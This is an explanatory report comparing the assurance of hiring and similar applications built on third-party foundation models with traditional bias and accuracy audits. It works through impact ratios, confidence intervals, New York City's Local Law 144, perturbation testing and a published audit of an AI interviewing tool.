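# Assurance for Applications Built on Third-Party Foundation Models, Compared with Traditional Audits for Bias and Accuracy

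## What is being assured when an application runs on someone else's model?

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that many organisations adapt to many tasks. The most common examples are language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Most organisations that use a foundation model did not train it. They access it over the internet, on computers that another company runs. They then write instructions for it and connect it to their own documents and software to build an application, such as a customer-service assistant, a summariser of medical reports or a screener of job candidates. A hospital, an employer or a regulator then has to decide whether to trust that application.

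Machine-learning audits developed around a simpler case, in which an organisation trained or commissioned a model for a single task and an auditor tested it for accuracy and bias on data with known answers. How much of that method applies to a third-party, general-purpose model depends on what the auditor examines and who is responsible for it.

### Audit and assurance

An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria. People want assurance from an audit. Assurance gives someone who must rely on a stated claim justified confidence in it, based on evidence that a competent party has examined.

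ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the final draft of an international vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a defined property stays within stated limits, with a stated uncertainty, for a stated period and under stated conditions. "The tool is fair" includes none of these details. "From January to June, among applicants for sales jobs at this employer, women passed the screening at no less than 80% of the men's rate" comes much closer, and evidence could support or refute it.

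Accountants have worked out in most detail how one party gives such confidence to another. Their international standard for matters other than historical accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, cited here in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' 2022 edition. In an engagement under this standard, an examiner, called the practitioner, examines a subject that is measured against criteria. The practitioner needs evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and gives a written conclusion to intended users, who rely on it. A responsible party answers for the subject. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists published standards, an organisation's own policies and the law as possible sources of criteria. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), adds that the subject must be identifiable and open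 to consistent measurement, and that the responsible party must acknowledge its responsibility. These conditions become more than formalities when part of the subject belongs to another company.

An examiner can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the examiner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion outright. For limited assurance, the examiner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the information is materially wrong.

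A recent audit of a hiring product shows most of these elements. Eightfold, which makes recruitment software, sells a tool that interviews candidates and helps to assess their answers against the employer's criteria. Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias* (2026) reports the results of an audit by the independent firm BABL AI. The audit covered the tool's scores and the company's governance and risk assessment, and the conclusion was a pass on all three. The bias criteria came from New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit. Eightfold ran the tests and BABL AI gave an opinion. This is close to what the accountants' standard calls an attestation engagement; in a direct engagement, the examiner does the measuring. An employer who reads only the word "pass" will miss that the evidence was uneven. Results by gender and age came from real interviews, but Eightfold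 had too few real records on race, so for those results a language model played the candidates in synthetic interviews.

Researchers do not agree on how to use the terms "audit" and "assurance". In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" only for a check on a system's outcomes, usually done after launch to find faults. They use "assurance" for a broader process that also examines how those outcomes were produced, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve it. An audit is one large component of that process. They acknowledge that other researchers call all of this "audit", and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) describes the term as contested. The choice of word matters less than whether the examiner looks only at what a system produces or also at how people built it. When an application runs on a third-party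 model, much of that building happened at a company that never agreed to be examined.

### Two cases

Suppose a lender trains a credit classifier on ten years of its own loan records. Each record holds the applicant's income, debts and payment history, and shows whether the borrower repaid. The model estimates each new applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone above a cut-off. The lender owns the data, the code and the model, and sets aside some of the old loans to test the model.

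Suppose a software company builds an application that scores job interviews, and an employer buys it. The application sends each of a candidate's answers to a language model that a third company hosts, and gets back a score from 1 to 5 with a short written reason. Recruiters read both before deciding whom to call. Nobody at the software company or the employer has seen the model's training data or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

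Both cases are invented, but they are not far from real practice. Eightfold's product does much the same job as the interview scorer, and its public audit summary does not name the underlying model or its supplier.

### Who supplies what

Any such arrangement has three roles. The model provider trains and supplies the foundation model, the application developer builds a product around it, and the deployer puts that product to use. In the interview case these are three separate companies, but a bank that builds its own chatbot on a hosted model is both developer and deployer. The labels vary between authors. For example, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the model provider the "developer".

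AI supply networks extend well beyond an application developer and its model provider. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Starting from 36 model providers, they searched more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers to companies that sell finished products. Their map omits private deals and is densest around the large model providers, so it often won't help an auditor find out what a particular hiring tool depends on. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives an example of a hiring product with several layers of suppliers. Software that reads scanned text supplies a text-extraction tool, whose output is used to predict candidate quality for the hiring product. A flaw in the software that reads the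 scans can affect every later step, including the hiring product.

Knowledge is spread just as unevenly along the chain. The people who use a system understand best what they will do with it and what happens if it fails, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out, but they may never hear of failures already found upstream. In the interview case, the employer knows the job, the software company knows the instructions it wrote, and the model provider knows how it trained the model.

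An application built on another company's model does not fit the accountants' arrangement of examiner, responsible party and user. The software company can answer for its own instructions and filters, but not in the same way for the model. The model's provider could, but it is not a party to the engagement. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists poor access to information as a barrier to assurance work, and attributes this to audited firms that guard commercial secrets, have other priorities or do not see the risks. When another company hosts the model, the audited firm may have little information about it to share, even if it is willing.

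According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that train the most capable models, an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. This is persuasive for claims about rare or hidden behaviour, which tests of the application may never trigger. It is less persuasive for a claim that men and women passed a screening at similar rates, because an auditor can check that from the scores without an audit of the model.

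An upstream audit would not be enough either. ICAEW's *Assuring AI foundation models* (2025) reports a panel at which Franki Hackett of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton warned against taking comfort from a security certificate and a famous vendor. She argued that the risk depends on how the customer implements the model in its own environment.

### The parts of an application

That environment contains many components besides the model. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual ones. Following one interview answer through them is the easiest way to see what they do.

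The answer first passes through an input filter, which screens or alters text before the model receives it. Here the filter removes the candidate's name and address. The software company chose the filter and can show an auditor how it works.

Next, the application combines the answer with a system prompt, the model's standing instructions, which here tell it to score from 1 to 5, give a reason and disregard spelling. The software company writes most of this prompt, and the employer may add lines. A retrieval step then searches a knowledge base for relevant passages, here from the job description and the employer's scoring guide, and places them beside the answer. The employer controls those documents and the software company controls the search, so a bad score may come from an outdated guide or from a search that fetched the guide for another job.

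The model reads all of this and produces a score and a reason. Only the provider controls the model, and the provider may change or retire it.

Many applications also let the model call tools, which are other software that can look up information or take an action. The interview scorer has one tool, which writes the score into the employer's recruitment records. The software company decides which tools the model may call, and the employer grants access to its records. The last component is the software company's output filter, which checks the model's response before it goes any further. It might reject a score of 7 or delete a remark about the candidate's age. It can also check that a tool call is safe and valid before the call runs.

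In practice, it is less clear who controls what. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the foundation model outsiders can access is often "filtered", meaning that the model provider has already added components that allow or block certain behaviour. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can also add its own system prompt, often without those further down knowing. A list of every component the software company built may therefore omit things that affect the score.

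All this is a reason to assess the whole application and not the model alone. The Global AI Assurance Pilot did so when it paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), from AI Verify Foundation, the Singapore non-profit that ran the pilot, gives two reasons. Context matters, since a clinic can tolerate far less fabricated information than an internal helpdesk, and applications are complex, since every connection to existing data and software is another place to fail. An auditor can run an output test, which judges only what the application produces, or a component test, which examines one part of it. IMDA recommends both, because an application may answer correctly even when one part is faulty, for example when its search fetches irrelevant documents.

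### What the older audit took for granted

Set beside the credit classifier, the interview scorer lacks most of what the older kind of audit relied on.

| Assumption | Credit classifier | Interview scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Known training data | The lender's own loan records | The model provider holds the data; the software company and the employer have not seen it |
| A fixed model | Changes only when the lender changes it | The model provider can alter or retire it |
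| One purpose | Estimates the risk of default | A general-purpose model that a prompt turns into a scorer |
| A numeric or categorical output | A probability, then approve or refuse | A score with free-text reasons, both of which can vary between runs |
| Labelled test data | Past loans with known repayment | No record of the "right" score for an answer |
| An owner who can retrain | The lender | The software company can change what surrounds the model, but not retrain the model itself |

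The left-hand column slightly overstates what the lender can know. For instance, the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The right-hand column also needs qualifying. The interview scorer returns a number, so an auditor can still calculate impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates. Some model providers also offer fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this as joint work, in which the customer brings data and expertise while the provider supplies the base model and the computers. Fine-tuning lets the customer influence the model's behaviour, though the customer still doesn't possess the model. The customer can switch suppliers, but this may be expensive because, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes, applications come to depend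 on one model's idiosyncrasies.

Not all six breaks come from using someone else's model. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, sells a tool that scores answers to an employer's top three interview questions. Its production system uses no external foundation model, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025). The outside firm that tested it still had to define what counted as an objectively good or bad answer. It also found that the outputs varied and drifted so much that it was hard to decide how many times to repeat a test. Language models pose these difficulties regardless of who owns them. Hidden training data, changes made by another company and the inability to retrain do come from using someone else's model, and a better test set will not remove them.

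## How does a traditional audit for bias and accuracy work?

The lender's credit classifier is among the easiest machine-learning systems to audit because the lender owns both the model and the loan records. The figures in the walk-through below are illustrative.

### Auditing the credit classifier

The auditor and the lender first agree on the scope: the model version, the cut-off for refusing an applicant, the applicants and period the results should cover, the groups to compare, and the criteria. The cut-off is easy to overlook. A stricter one refuses more people and may widen or narrow the gap between groups, so a finding at one cut-off may not hold at another.

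The auditor then tests the model on old loans that the lender held out of training, because a model can fit quirks in its training records and perform better on them than on new applicants. The auditor must also know each borrower's group. Suppose the lender supplies 2,000 such loans, half to borrowers in group A and half to borrowers in group B. The auditor runs the original applications through the model and compares each decision with what the borrower later did. A confusion matrix counts the loans in each combination of decision and outcome.

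| | Group A, repaid | Group A, defaulted | Group B, repaid | Group B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 810 | 20 | 540 | 80 |
| Model refuses | 90 | 80 | 60 | 320 |

Approving a borrower who repaid is a true positive (TP), and approving one who defaulted is a false positive (FP). Refusing a borrower who repaid is a false negative (FN), and refusing one who defaulted is a true negative (TN). An auditor could instead treat default as the "positive" outcome, which would swap "positive" and "negative" in these names, so the auditor has to state the convention in the report.

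Accuracy is the share of decisions that were correct. It is 87.5% overall, 89% for group A and 86% for group B. These figures alone are a poor guide to the model's value. In group A, 90% of borrowers repaid, so approving everyone in the group would have given more correct decisions than the model did. The model may still be worth using if a default costs much more than a lost customer, but accuracy weights both mistakes equally.

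For this reason auditors also look at each kind of error separately, group by group.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 810 ÷ 900 = 90% | 540 ÷ 600 = 90% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% | 80 ÷ 400 = 20% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group | 830 ÷ 1,000 = 83% | 620 ÷ 1,000 = 62% |
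| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 810 ÷ 830 = 98% | 540 ÷ 620 = 87% |

True positive rate parity holds when people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. False positive rate parity is the same condition for people who would default. This model meets both. The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and here it is 62 ÷ 83, or 0.75. That is below 0.80, the usual American benchmark, so the model looks unfair by this measure.

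### Why no model can satisfy every measure

The conflict does not come from careless modelling. Write r for the share of a group that would repay. The group's selection rate is then

selection rate = TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r)

If the two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, the gap between their selection rates is

gap = (TPR − FPR) × (r for group A − r for group B)

In the example, the gap is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points. It disappears only if both groups repay at the same rate or if TPR equals FPR, which would make the model useless because it would approve good and bad risks equally often. Even a perfect model, with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero, would approve 90% of group A and 60% of group B.

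Suppose the lender equalizes selection rates by approving another 210 people in group B, for a total of 830. The model refused only 60 people in group B who repaid, so at least 150 of the extra approvals would go to people who defaulted. The false positive rate for group B would rise from 20% to at least 57.5%. Precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, will also differ between groups when error rates are equal but repayment rates are not, unless the model never approves a defaulter.

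An auditor cannot report that a model is "fair" without saying which measure of fairness they used, and the choice depends on whose interests matter most. A creditworthy applicant has most reason to care about the true positive rate, while someone worried about a whole neighbourhood losing access to credit will look at selection rates, and the lender will look at precision. Agreeing on the measure before anyone sees the results removes the temptation to pick whichever gives the best result.

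The test data also leaves out the applicants the lender refused. If its loan officers used to reject all but the strongest applicants from group B, the group B borrowers in the test set are unusually strong, and the error rates may not hold for next year's applicants. Adding more held-out loans of the same kind would not fix this.

The audit ends with a report. A useful report gives the counts behind every rate, the number of people whose group is unknown, the uncertainty of each result, and the version and cut-off tested. It also gives the auditor's conclusion about whether the system met the agreed criteria.

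### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Of the four measures in the table, only the selection rate can be calculated without knowing who repaid. This makes the impact ratio attractive in hiring, where nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have performed. It also means that the ratio does not measure accuracy, so a tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1.00.

The 0.80 benchmark is the four-fifths rule from American federal guidelines, under which enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, calls it "merely a rule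 of thumb".

Their illustration of the arithmetic has 100 men and 100 women applying for a job. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80, exactly on the line. But these are small numbers, and another 200 applicants from the same pool would give a somewhat different ratio. The usual way to estimate how different is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately

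√[(1 − 0.40) ÷ 40 + (1 − 0.50) ÷ 50] = √0.025 ≈ 0.158

The natural logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.533 and 0.087, which convert back to a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 1.09. The data are compatible with a tool that selects women at three-fifths of the men's rate and with one that slightly favours women. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the interval would be about 0.73 to 0.88. That rules out equal selection rates, but the true ratio could still be above or below 0.80.

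The federal guidelines behind the rule may not remain in force. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (when a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others) are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 to rescind part of the guidelines, effective January 2027. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers should keep monitoring because they will still be liable for disparate impact even without the guidelines. New York City has separately written the impact ratio into its own rules.

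### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known law to require this kind of audit. Employers and employment agencies may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The duty falls on the employer. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance on the law from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains that the company that sells the tool may commission an audit and share it with customers but does not have to.

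The city's definition of a covered tool leaves employers a good deal of discretion. The tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, weigh more than any other single factor, or overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as other factors can conclude that the law does not apply. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has decided that its tool is not covered. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), which found only 13 distinct audit reports, calls this situation "null compliance".

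The calculation depends on what the tool does. For a selection tool, which moves candidates forward or sorts them into classes, the auditor compares each group's selection rate. For a scoring tool, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, then calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who scored above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

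The median is convenient because an auditor can use it without knowing how an employer uses the scores, but it can miss a disparity in whom the employer actually selects. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of those are men, women are selected for interview at a third of the rate of men.

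Auditors must calculate the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The categories in the city's examples produce 23 groups, some of them very small. In the city's example of a selection tool, the only ratio below 0.80 is for Native American women, at 0.79. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but must still publish the group's numbers and justify the omission.

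The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

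Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. DCWP explains that the law does not require any specific action on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and an employer could publish that figure and comply fully with the law. So the "pass" that BABL AI gave Eightfold's interviewing tool cannot mean that the tool met a fairness threshold set by this law.

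### What the published audits contained

The city keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues searched employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, as well as auditors' websites. They also ran repeated keyword searches, compared their list with those of other researchers, and looked for more audits on an auditor's site whenever they found one there. The search took hundreds of hours over about 18 months. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team could save it.

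The collection is probably close to everything a determined member of the public could have found, but it is not a sample of all hiring tools in the city. Employers with embarrassing results had an incentive to decide the law did not cover them, so the results of unpublished audits could well be worse.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. This does not show that half the tools discriminate. An audit with 23 groups has many chances to produce one low ratio, and each group is compared with the one that did best, which in small samples depends partly on luck. Counting individual ratios suggests a smaller problem, since 96% of the ratios in the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.80. But neither count is very reliable, because so many people are missing from the calculations.

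Applicants often decline to give their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed. In several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with known data. The employer cannot guess the missing information from names, because DCWP bars inferred demographic data from these audits.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, they might all belong to the group in question, and the tool might have rejected or selected every one of them. The group's true selection rate then lies between

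selected ÷ (applicants + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

The city's own example of a selection tool shows how wide this range can be. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, the group with the highest selection rate, for an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. These are extreme assumptions, but a mild one can also reverse the result. Black applicants made up about 15% of those with a known race. If they made up the same share of the unknown group (38 people) and the tool rejected all of them, the ratio would be 0.77.

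Across the published audits that disclosed the number of unknowns, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.80 under the extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that missing applicants were distributed among groups in the same proportions as the known ones. The second figure is more realistic, though it still allows for the worst treatment of the missing people within each group. Both figures show how often the published data could not rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule, not how many tools violate it.

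Pooling data from several employers can also hide a disparity at one of them. The city lets an auditor combine data from employers that use the same tool, even if they set different cut-offs and use it for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the combined result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Readers of an employer's audit often could not tell how much of the data came from that employer. The researchers found identical figures in reports that different companies posted about tools from the vendor HireVue, and thought it likely that the reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington drew on the same underlying analyses.

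Of the reports, 75% used historical data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and 9% did not make the source clear. The city permits test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but DCWP has not defined that phrase or set a standard for the test data. One audit used a random-number function to generate the applicants' scores, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate, so neither showed how the tool treats people.

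In 86% of the audits, the researchers also could not find the date on which the employer first used the tool, which the law requires. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. One auditor gave passes even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor recorded a fail.

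These faults arose in traditional audits, where the system had a single task and simple outputs and city rules set the formula, so they can occur without a language model or a third-party host. The credit example shows what the method can do when the data are complete and the owner cooperates. Ordinary practice has never reached that ideal, so audits of newer applications should not be judged against it as though it were the norm.

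### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement ineffective. DCWP had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential problems among the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

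These were potential violations that nobody has tested in a hearing. They concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI Consulting, which conducts many of these audits. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the comparison shows how closely the city read those audits, but not how many employers had published none.

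The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would miss some violations, because a rejected candidate has no way to tell that an impact ratio is wrong.

DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, review bias audits more thoroughly, and consult the city's technology office. It declined to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, to research why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

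Enforcement policy changed more in 2026 than the rules did. In late August, DCWP's public page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed only the original law and rule. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. DCWP gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Commissioner Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, predicts more aggressive and data-driven investigations and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The audit's race and sex categories may also need attention, because Local Law 144 borrows them from a federal reporting form, the EEO-1, and the EEOC proposed in July 2026 to abolish the requirement to file it.

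## Can the traditional bias audit be applied to a language-model application?

Part of the traditional bias audit can be applied to a language-model application. If the application produces a score or a decision, an auditor can compare how often each group passes, and the arithmetic is the same whether the result came from a credit classifier or a language model. For the interview scorer, the auditor needs the scores, the employer's cut-off, and the sex and race that candidates reported. The auditor can then calculate the impact ratio, its confidence interval and the allowance for missing people as before.

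Error rates are harder to compare. The lender knows which borrowers repaid, but no record shows which interview answers deserved a 4. The employer could ask experienced recruiters to grade a sample of answers without knowing who gave them. IMDA advises that such a sample include enough good and bad cases from every group to support a comparison, which is difficult when some groups are very small. Recruiters also bring their own prejudices to the grading, so a tool that matched their grades perfectly could still be unfair.

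A language model has problems of its own: it can infer a candidate's sex or race from the wording of an answer, attach a stereotyped explanation to an unchanged score, and give the same answer different scores on different runs. To detect these problems, an auditor has to change the inputs deliberately and compare the results.

### Perturbation testing

A perturbation test changes one attribute that should not matter and checks whether the output changes. The auditor might take a real interview transcript, replace "Daniel" with "Danielle", and run both versions through the application. The auditor doesn't need to know the right score, because both versions should get the same one. The test also doesn't require access to the model's internals.

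A direct test changes a name or a stated gender. It may miss any bias in the interview scorer, because the input filter removes names but candidates reveal a good deal about themselves in other ways. IMDA gives the example of a CV that mentions completing National Service, which in Singapore suggests a male citizen. A proxy test changes only a clue of this kind. A combined test changes several attributes together, such as gender and caring responsibilities. It can detect a model that marks down mothers but not fathers, which separate tests of gender and parenthood could miss.

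The simplest measure is the decision-flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the attribute does. The auditor can also record how far scores move, since a fall from 5 to 4 may matter to a recruiter even if both scores are above the cut-off.

The audit also needs to check the explanation. In an example from IMDA, a candidate is still "recommended" after their gender is changed, but the stated reason is now that a person of that gender is naturally suited to the role. Recruiters who use the interview scorer read the reason along with the score, so a stereotype in the reason could affect whom they call. A simple rule can detect a changed decision, but judging a changed explanation requires a human reader or an LLM judge (a language model used to grade another system's output).

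A difference between two explanations may come from the wording of the inputs rather than from a stereotype. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five language models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that had the same work history but different signs of gender and ethnicity. The models' recommendations used more words about warmth and fewer about assertiveness for the female versions. But the researchers had put words like "empathetic" in the female résumés and words like "decisive" in the male ones. When they removed from both recommendations the words that differed between the two résumés, the gap shrank sharply. An auditor who skips this step may mistake wording repeated from the résumés for a stereotype.

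### Separating bias from chance

In a hypothetical example, an auditor makes two versions of each of 400 interviews, identical except that one contains a man's name and the other a woman's. The decision differs in 20 of the pairs, a flip rate of 5%. In 14 of those 20 pairs only the man's version passes, and in the other 6 only the woman's does.

If the name made no difference, each of the 20 changed decisions would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The 380 unchanged pairs have no bearing on the direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is

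p = 2 × [C(20,14) + C(20,15) + … + C(20,20)] ÷ 2²⁰ = 2 × 60,460 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.12

where C(20,14) is the number of ways to choose 14 pairs out of 20. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. A tool that ignored the name would produce a split this uneven about one time in nine, so the evidence of bias is weak. It is also weak evidence of fairness. The woman's version passed 8 fewer times in 400, a gap of 2 percentage points, and an approximate 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to just over 4 points. If the auditor doubled the sample and found the same proportions, 28 against 12, p would fall to about 0.02.

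To interpret the 5% flip rate, the auditor needs to rerun identical inputs and measure how often the decisions change anyway. If 4% of decisions change between identical runs, most of the 20 flips are probably noise, and the employer has a reliability problem to deal with first. If only 0.5% change, the name is probably responsible for most of the flips, even though they go in both directions. That could happen if the model favoured men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs. The two effects would partly cancel in the McNemar test, so the auditor should look at both the flip rate and the direction of the flips.

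Chance flips come mostly from borderline candidates. If a candidate passes with probability q on each run, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when q is 0.5 and about 2% when q is 0.99. The rerun therefore has to use the same candidates as the perturbation test. Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls randomness, may help, but Keita and colleagues point out that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical outputs. Scoring each version several times and comparing the averages is safer.

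The four-fifths rule is a poor standard for tests like this. If 200 of the men's versions in the example passed, then 192 of the women's did, and the impact ratio is 0.96. The ratio would fall below 0.80 only if the tool passed at least 41 fewer of the women's versions, even though the answers are the same. A tolerance of that size makes some sense for real applicants, who differ in many ways besides their sex. When the answers are identical, any gap that persists across repeated runs comes from the attribute the auditor changed.

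### Two audits that used synthetic candidates

Data on real applicants is often scarce. OECD's *FairNow*, a vendor's account of its own testing method, explains that a company may have no data because it hasn't launched its tool, or may have too little on some groups. FairNow therefore builds synthetic résumés from templates, varying only the signs of race and gender.

The test of MIND Interview's scoring tool, part of the Singapore pilot, used a similar approach. In AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)*, the testing firm Fairly AI, since renamed Asenion, describes creating synthetic candidates of different sexes and races and giving them all the same fixed answers. It randomized the other profile details so that they would not confound the comparison. It scored the answers repeatedly, using statistics to estimate the minimum number of runs, and compared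 the groups by sex, by race and by both together. The threshold was an impact ratio of 0.80. A separate check looked for interview questions about age and for age-related information in the tool's explanations.

The design is good, except that the threshold is far too lenient for candidates who all give the same answers. The published account describes the method well enough to copy, but it omits the sample sizes, number of runs and impact ratios, so readers cannot tell whether the tool was fair.

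BABL AI's audit of Eightfold's AI Interviewer is much more informative. In this product, one language model writes questions based on the job description and the candidate's résumé, and asks follow-up questions when an answer is incomplete. Software turns the spoken answers into text, and another language model scores the transcript from 0 to 5 on each of several criteria. Hiring managers see only the average. Eightfold did the testing in May 2026, using its customers' most common job descriptions with the default questions and scoring criteria. BABL AI inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed employees and watched some of the analysis. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), dated 29 June, gives these results:

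| Comparison | Data | Candidates | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Real interviews from 2025, self-reported gender | 1,250 men, 395 women | 0.990 (women) |
| Age | Real interviews from 2025, inferred age | 121 over 40, 2,759 under 40 | 0.902 (under 40) |
| Race and ethnicity | Synthetic interviews | 238 in each of 7 groups | 0.963 (Native American or Alaskan Native) |
| Gender with race and ethnicity | Synthetic interviews | 119 in each of 14 groups | 0.939 (Native American or Alaskan Native men; Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women) |

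The gender result is the strongest. The usual formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.93 to 1.06 for the women's ratio, well above 0.80. BABL AI published no confidence intervals itself, although its criteria required Eightfold to supply an uncertainty analysis.

However, the audit's gender comparison left out 1,235 people, 43% of the total, whose gender was unknown. They may not have been typical. The age figures cover all 2,880 candidates, and if both comparisons used the same median score, about 69% of those of unknown gender scored at or above it, compared with 75% of the others.

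Eightfold also counted candidates who scored exactly the median, although the city's rules count only those who scored above it. Overall, about 73% of the real candidates scored at or above the median. No more than half can have scored above it, so more than a fifth must have scored exactly the median. Excluding them could raise or lower the ratios.

For the synthetic interviews, Eightfold had a language model play the candidates. It gave the model 12 personas, such as "competent", "anxious" and "evasive", and indicated race only through a name, which a language model had also generated. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring racial groups comes to only 6 interviews out of 238.

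BABL AI's opinion letter drew special attention to this part of the audit, warning that synthetic interviews may differ from real ones and that the results are therefore more uncertain. BABL AI did not modify its opinion, but it stated that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free".

### What synthetic candidates can and cannot show

Synthetic candidates let an auditor hold qualifications fixed, which is impossible with real applicants. They are a good way to test whether a name, a pronoun or a college changes a model's output, and to include groups too small to appear in the employer's records.

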